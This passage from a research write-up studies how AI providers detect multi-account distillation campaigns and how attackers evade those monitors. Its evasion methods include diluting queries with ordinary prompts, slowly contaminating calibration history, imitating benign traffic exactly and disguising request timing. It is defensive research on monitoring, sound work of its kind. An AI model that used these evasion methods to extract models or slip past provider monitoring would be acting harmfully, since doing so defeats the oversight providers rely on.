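In the final evaluation, Khilar paired every attacked window with the same window without the attack. A detection counted only if the alarm went off in the attacked window but not in the other, which excluded alarms caused by ordinary users.

#### Looking for accounts that deviate together

The monitor first combines the embeddings of each account's queries into a fingerprint of the topics the account keeps returning to. It then subtracts the average traffic of the previous four weeks and rescales the result, so that an account does not stand out merely for asking about a popular topic.

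The monitor compares each pair of accounts by taking the dot product $y_a\cdot y_b$ of their adjusted fingerprints, which is large when both accounts deviate from normal traffic in the same direction. It puts the dot products for all pairs into a matrix and computes the top eigenvector, which weights each account by how much it contributes to the strongest common pattern. The candidate group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

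The group then gets a suspicion score:

$$T=\log S_{\text{broad}}-\log S_{\text{fine}}.$$

$S$ measures how concentrated the group's queries are compared with independent ones, either within broad topics or among near-duplicates. The score is high for accounts that share a subject without sending near-copies of the same text. Khilar calls this the two-scale test. Its main practical advantage is that changes in the whole service's traffic largely cancel, because the test compares two properties of the same group.

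An attacker can weaken this monitor by diluting the campaign with ordinary prompts. Suppose each of the 50 colluding accounts deviates by 1 unit in the direction of mathematics. Ignoring random noise, their common pattern has a strength of $50\times1^2=50$. One chemistry student who deviates by 5 units has a strength of $5^2=25$, so the monitor picks the campaign. If half of the campaign's queries are ordinary, each colluding account deviates by only 0.5, the campaign's strength falls to $50\times0.5^2=12.5$, and the monitor picks the student instead.

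Khilar's remedy, called hollowing, deletes each account's product with itself and scales all fingerprints to the same length. It also removes the average deviation of all accounts that week. If $\tilde Y$ holds the fingerprints after that last step and $\Delta$ holds their squared lengths on its diagonal, the new matrix is

$$R=\Delta^{-1/2}\left(\tilde Y\tilde Y^{\top}-\Delta\right)\Delta^{-1/2}.$$

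In the example, the student's strength becomes zero because nobody else deviates in the same direction. The campaign's strength is 49 with or without dilution. Real fingerprints are noisy, so dilution still helps the attacker, but much less. Hollowed selection uses this matrix to find its candidate group and then applies the two-scale score. A third detector, multi-outlier selection, examines up to 20 patterns instead of only the strongest in the same matrix and keeps the highest score.

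### Benign coordination

A search for the most coordinated group always finds one, because ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework in the same week, and a company may send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. To be visible, a campaign must score higher than the most distinctive benign groups from nearly all weeks.

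This rule depends on the provider's honest customers as much as on the attacker. The same campaign could stand out at a service with varied users but go undetected at one where many companies run automated jobs. A provider can measure how coordinated its users are without any examples of attacks, by dividing the strength of the strongest pattern in the hollowed matrix by the strength of the strongest pattern after shuffling queries among accounts. This ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks, so users were barely more coordinated than chance, but it was 2.22 in later weeks of the same log.

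#### Why an exact match defeats every query test

Suppose a benign group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction $\pi$ of ordinary weeks, independently of everyone else. A week with the campaign then looks the same as an ordinary week with that group in it. An alarm that catches the campaign must go off for the group just as often, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ has

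$$\text{power}\le\frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

If such a group appears in one week out of ten and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no test of the queries can catch more than 10% of campaigns. If it appears every other week, the limit is 2%. The argument covers every possible pooling rule. It applies to queries the same reasoning that Hopper and colleagues used to prove that perfect steganography is undetectable.

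Other fields have the same problem. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026), which studies manipulated online ratings among other things, states that its method may fail against attacks that match the outcomes it monitors or that use disposable identities.

Relays are the campaigns most likely to achieve an exact match, because they forward requests from real customers. But a relay might mix several people's conversations in one account or forward only its most valuable requests, and either could make it detectable. Khilar did not simulate relays, so it is unknown how detectable they are in practice.

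#### Why a small gap buys time

If the match is not exact, evidence accumulates as in Wald's sequential test. If weekly scores are independent, the average detection time is again about $\ln(1/\alpha)/D$, now measured in weeks. With a 1% limit on false alarms, detection takes about five weeks when the divergence $D$ is 1 and 46 weeks when it is 0.1. An imperfect imitation therefore delays the alarm, and the attacker may finish before it sounds.

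Khilar also worked out which campaign is hardest to detect for a given share of useful queries. It consists of the prompts that real users already send, with the useful ones somewhat more frequent. In WildChat, 1.48% of benign prompts were mathematical. Over twelve weeks, a campaign of 19,680 queries could therefore include 291 mathematical ones and match the usual share exactly. A square-root law limits the extra ones to about

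$$\sqrt{2\times0.0148\times0.9852\times19{,}680\times\ln100}\approx51.$$

This limit applies to an ideal monitor that already knows which accounts to watch. Real monitors have to find those accounts first, so an attacker can leak more data undetected.

### Seventeen untouched weeks

Khilar made many design choices after seeing results on the development weeks. Such choices tend to make a monitor look better than it is, even when nobody intends it. The final evaluation therefore used 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not influenced any of the choices. Khilar froze the code, wrote down 13 predictions, and then ran the evaluation once. The 31 preceding weeks served only as calibration history.

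The ranges below cover results from two sentence encoders on small windows and from one of them on whole weeks of 260 to 469 accounts. The hardest campaign was run only on the small windows, and the benchmark rows use only one encoder.

| Traffic | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.0% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 1.9% | 0% to 2.5% |
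| Prompts from a maths dataset | 86% to 90% | 100% | 97% to 100% |
| The same, half diluted with ordinary prompts | 0% | 50% to 96% | 0% |
| Hardest campaign to detect | 0% | 3% to 4% | 0% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Harmless benchmark run from 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

All three detectors nearly always caught the undiluted campaign. Monitors that judged accounts one at a time had almost never caught it on the development weeks, so pooling the accounts helps a lot here. With the main encoder and small windows, the false-alarm rates were 1.8% to 1.9%, and Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the rate they aim for. The estimate is rough because two or three of the 17 weeks produced all the false alarms.

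Of the three methods, only hollowed selection still caught diluted campaigns in the later weeks. Multi-outlier selection had caught 36% to 42% of them in the development weeks but no longer did. Searching 20 patterns gives benign groups more chances to score high, which raises the threshold. Benign users were also more coordinated in the later weeks, and the colluding accounts no longer scored above them. A provider relying on the development results would have deployed a detector that was useless against this attacker.

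A much simpler test, which checked for unusual volumes of queries on any topic, caught 37% of diluted campaigns in the small windows with a 1.5% false-alarm rate. It beat two of the three elaborate detectors there, but its false-alarm rate rose to 6–11% in the other settings.

An attacker can also try to control which accounts the monitor flags. On the development weeks, this completely defeated the plain two-scale test, which flagged five expendable accounts and none of the other 45. Hollowed selection still flagged about half of those 45, because it uses only the direction of each account's deviation, not its size.

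#### Benchmarking looks like distillation

The benchmark rows show the monitor's most serious practical weakness. A customer comparing models may send all the questions from a public maths test through several accounts. The monitor flags that customer about as often as it flags a distiller, because both send an unusually high proportion of maths questions. Hollowed selection does better with only three accounts, but it flagged every benchmark run that used ten.

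The false-alarm rate in the table doesn't include these alarms because it covers only the chat users in WildChat. A commercial service has many customers who evaluate models, so its false-alarm rate could be far higher. The monitor detects accounts that have moved together towards an unusual topic, but a person still has to find out why. Khilar recommends using alarms only to choose accounts for human review.

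### Contaminated calibration data

The monitor compares each week with past weeks that the provider believes were benign. An attacker who starts small and grows slowly can get early activity included in that history, so the full campaign no longer looks unusual. Khilar tested a campaign that grew steadily over the eight weeks before the test.

| Detector | Detection after a sudden start | Detection after slow growth |
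|---|---|---|
| Hollowed selection | 98% | 32% |
| Multi-outlier selection | 89% | 0% |
| Two-scale test, threshold from all past weeks | 80% | 2% |
| Two-scale test, threshold from the past eight weeks | 79% | 32% |

A long history gives little protection against contamination. To get a 1% false-alarm rate, the provider sets the threshold at the score that only 1% of past windows exceeded. Once contaminated windows make up more than 1% of the history, their scores can determine the threshold. In a 31-week history, each week supplies about 3% of the windows, so one heavily contaminated week could determine the threshold.

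Liu and colleagues found similar damage when they mixed attack queries into their benign reference. The slow version is more worrying because the attacker can add queries to the reference through normal use of the service, without access to the provider's data. Khilar regards it as the most serious threat to every detector in the study, and the result was far worse than the locked predictions allowed for.

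### What the attacker has learned by the first alarm

To measure each campaign's value, Khilar trained a small model on the prompts and answers the campaign would have collected, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The main student model was SmolLM2-360M, an open model with 360 million parameters that solved 3.5% of the problems before this training.

| Campaign | Gain from 1,000 queries | Gain from 3,000 queries | Gain from 10,000 queries |
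|---|---|---|---|
| Maths dataset | 7.5 points | 10.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Half diluted with ordinary prompts | 3.9 points | 7.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Real users' prompts, with more maths | Not tested | 2.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Maths problems rewritten in users' style | Not tested | 4.4 points | Not tested |

The last two campaigns evaded every detector. The better of them kept 42% of the gain from the undiluted campaign of the same size, so hiding cost the attacker at least 58%. Ordinary prompts taught the student nothing about mathematics, and the supply of prompts that were both useful and natural was small. (The campaign of real prompts did no better with 10,000 queries because the attacker's collection ran out of mathematical ones and had to repeat them.)

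The 42% figure probably understates how much a capable attacker could keep. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters rewrote the problems, and today's leading models write far more convincingly. A simple classifier classified only 395 of the 5,000 rewritten problems as real users' messages. After Khilar resampled all the rewrites to resemble real prompts as closely as possible, the campaign had only as much variety as about 151 different prompts.

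The measurements are also noisy. The student solved 14 of 400 problems before training and between 4 and 18 more after the covert campaigns. Each figure is an average of two training runs. The answers came from existing datasets and chat logs, so nobody has tested whether the results hold when a strong model supplies the answers.

Evading the monitor did not reduce the student's gains when the student already had the skill. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a slightly larger model, gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and no more from 900, and diluted campaigns did just as well. The student seems to have needed only a few examples of how to present an answer. Fifty accounts could collect 100 answers by sending two prompts each, and no weekly test could be expected to detect them. The trade-off between hiding and learning applies only to abilities that take many examples to teach.

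#### When the alarm comes

Khilar combined these gains with the detection times on the untouched weeks under two alarm rules. One rule raises an alarm in the first week that exceeds the 1% threshold. The other accumulates evidence and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Detector and campaign | Median time of first weekly alarm | Gain by then | Median time under the lifetime limit | Gain by then |
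|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-scale, maths dataset | Week 1 | 8.8 points | Week 3 | 12.7 points |
| Two-scale, half diluted | None in 16 weeks | – | None in 16 weeks | – |
| Hollowed, maths dataset | Week 1 | 8.8 points | Not tested | – |
| Hollowed, half diluted | Week 1 | 5.6 points | Not tested | – |

Dilution helps the attacker against the two-scale test. The attacker learns more slowly, but after about six weeks it has sent 10,000 queries and gained 12.1 points, more than the undiluted campaign had gained at its first alarm. Dilution hurts the attacker against hollowed selection, because the alarm still typically comes in the first week, when the attacker has gained 5.6 points instead of the 8.8 it gains without dilution.

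A drawback of the first-alarm rule is that a quarter of runs produced an alarm within 16 weeks even without an attack. The comparison would be much more useful with a lifetime limit for hollowed selection, which Khilar calls the most important number missing from the study.

An alarm also doesn't end the campaign. When the two-scale test raised an alarm in development weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged were colluding, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign. If the provider banned only those accounts, most of the campaign could continue. The attacker's final gain is therefore at least its gain at the first alarm.

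### Smaller shares of a larger service

Colluding accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these windows, whereas 50 colluding accounts on a service with 100,000 accounts would be 0.05%. Khilar built larger populations by combining benign users from different weeks, and kept the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 queries. The table gives oracle results, with the threshold chosen afterwards to produce 1% false alarms.

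| Accounts in the window | Colluding share | Two-scale test | Multi-outlier, undiluted | Multi-outlier, half diluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 100% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% | 93% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 100% | 17% |

The two-scale test failed because it selected the wrong accounts. When Khilar gave it the true list of colluding accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size, so the evidence was still in the traffic. The search had stopped at groups of ordinary users because they formed stronger patterns. Examining more patterns solved most of the problem.

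The successful results need a threshold that no provider could set. The best version that set its threshold from past data had a 5% false-alarm rate at 5,000 to 7,552 accounts and caught only 3% to 10% of diluted campaigns. When the colluding share was 2.5% or less, no detector was both reliable and close to its intended false-alarm rate. Even these results may be optimistic, because combining users from different weeks breaks up the coordinated behavior that homework deadlines and news events cause among real users.

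Dividing the service into smaller windows does not help if the colluding accounts end up in different windows. When each window contained a single colluding account, every detector failed in all 352 tests.

A provider that already knows some of the colluding accounts can find the rest much more easily. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar searched the hollowed matrix for the accounts most similar to them and recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign, in populations of up to 10,000. This was another oracle result and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size. Still, it suggests that query monitoring is more useful for extending a list of suspects than for producing the first one.

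### Defences and their costs

#### Frozen reference copies

Keeping an old copy of the calibration data that the campaign cannot have reached only partly solves the contamination problem. On the development weeks, slow growth had reduced the two-scale test's detection rate from 95% to 12%. Using a frozen copy from the early weeks raised it to 44%, but with 5.2% false alarms, because ordinary users' interests had changed since then.

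Khilar suggests keeping the frozen copy next to an updated one and checking how their thresholds diverge. An automatic version, which looked for a growing gap between scores against the two copies, caught only 3% of slowly growing campaigns. A person might do better, but there is no evidence yet that the problem has a good solution.

#### Accumulating evidence from week to week

The provider can also accumulate evidence with a method similar to the e-process for replayed responses. Each week, it ranks the current score among those of past benign windows and converts the rank into a bet. If the benign weeks are comparable, the lifetime false-alarm rate stays below 1%.

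The size of the history limits how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past windows, even the highest score ever seen multiplies the evidence by only about 9.4. Two such weeks give a factor of 89, short of the 100 that the provider needs, so the most obvious campaign takes three weeks to flag. The undiluted campaign had therefore gained 12.7 points when it was flagged, instead of 8.8. Any past attacks in the history also make the current one rank lower.

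#### Random throttling

A provider can also test for collusion by limiting the request rate of a suspicious group in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether activity rises in other accounts. A rise in those weeks would suggest collusion, because colluding accounts may take over the group's work, while unrelated customers have no reason to react.

This test needs no model of benign traffic. Twelve weeks with at least one throttled and one normal week allow $2^{12}-2=4{,}094$ schedules. The provider compares the observed response with the response it would have calculated under each of the other schedules. If the watched accounts don't react to the throttling, the real schedule is no more likely than any other to give an extreme result. This holds even if traffic drifts or the history is contaminated, because the provider chose the schedule at random.

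In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the flagged group. Campaigns that left the work undone escaped detection but lost 40% of their throughput. In populations of 10,000, the flagged group already contained all 50 colluding accounts, so none were left outside it to take over the work and there was no shift to detect.

Twelve weeks is a long time to let a suspected campaign run, and Khilar estimates that each detection would slow down 16 to 42 legitimate accounts. An honest team that moved its jobs to another account when one became slow also triggered the test in 82% to 98% of runs. The test can show that accounts share work, but many customers share work for good reasons.

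#### Request timing

The provider can add evidence that does not depend on the content of the queries. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies the times at which requests arrive and responses finish. A campaign needs software to decide which account sends the next request, and common ways of dividing requests among accounts leave regular timing patterns across them.

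The study simulated campaigns by an attacker who knew every detector, against a background of real traffic from Chutes, a public service that runs AI models. Khilar fixed the detectors in advance and measured how much speed the attacker had to give up to evade them all. When each account could send plenty of requests, evasion barely slowed the attacker. When the provider allowed only three requests a minute per account, the attacker could keep at best 55% to 61% of the original speed if running eight requests at a time, and 83% to 87% if running 40. Limits on request rates therefore make the timing monitor more useful, though they also affect customers.

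A campaign can evade the timing monitor by making each account's timing look like that of one steady, independent customer. Khilar proves that no timing test can then tell the campaign apart from honest automated jobs, for the same reason that no query test can detect an exact match. An attacker who hides both the content and the timing evades both monitors. The timing results are more realistic than the query results in that they include up to 3,069 real accounts at once, but the traffic covers only three separate hours.

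Legitimate sharing again causes false alarms. The real Chutes traffic contained groups of 46 and 56 accounts that evidently took turns under a common program, and the data don't show whether they were doing anything wrong. If honest groups of this kind outnumber campaigns ten to one, about 91% of the groups correctly flagged as sharing a program will be honest customers.

#### Restricting what distillers collect

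Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) measures success by how much data distillers obtain, which is more relevant than the number of alarms. It reports that they obtained about 90% to 99% less of Claude's written reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. According to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, Anthropic separated reasoning more strictly between conversations and accounts, filtered suspicious requests, and banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

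Two hours is much better than a weekly test, and restricting the reasoning reduces what an undetected attacker can learn. But the result comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company can count only the extraction it recognises. The result also does not show how well a distiller who knew the new filters would do.

The measures have also made the service worse for some honest customers. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no answer, and that several developers had to change their software. Anthropic says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic to fight these campaigns and doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.
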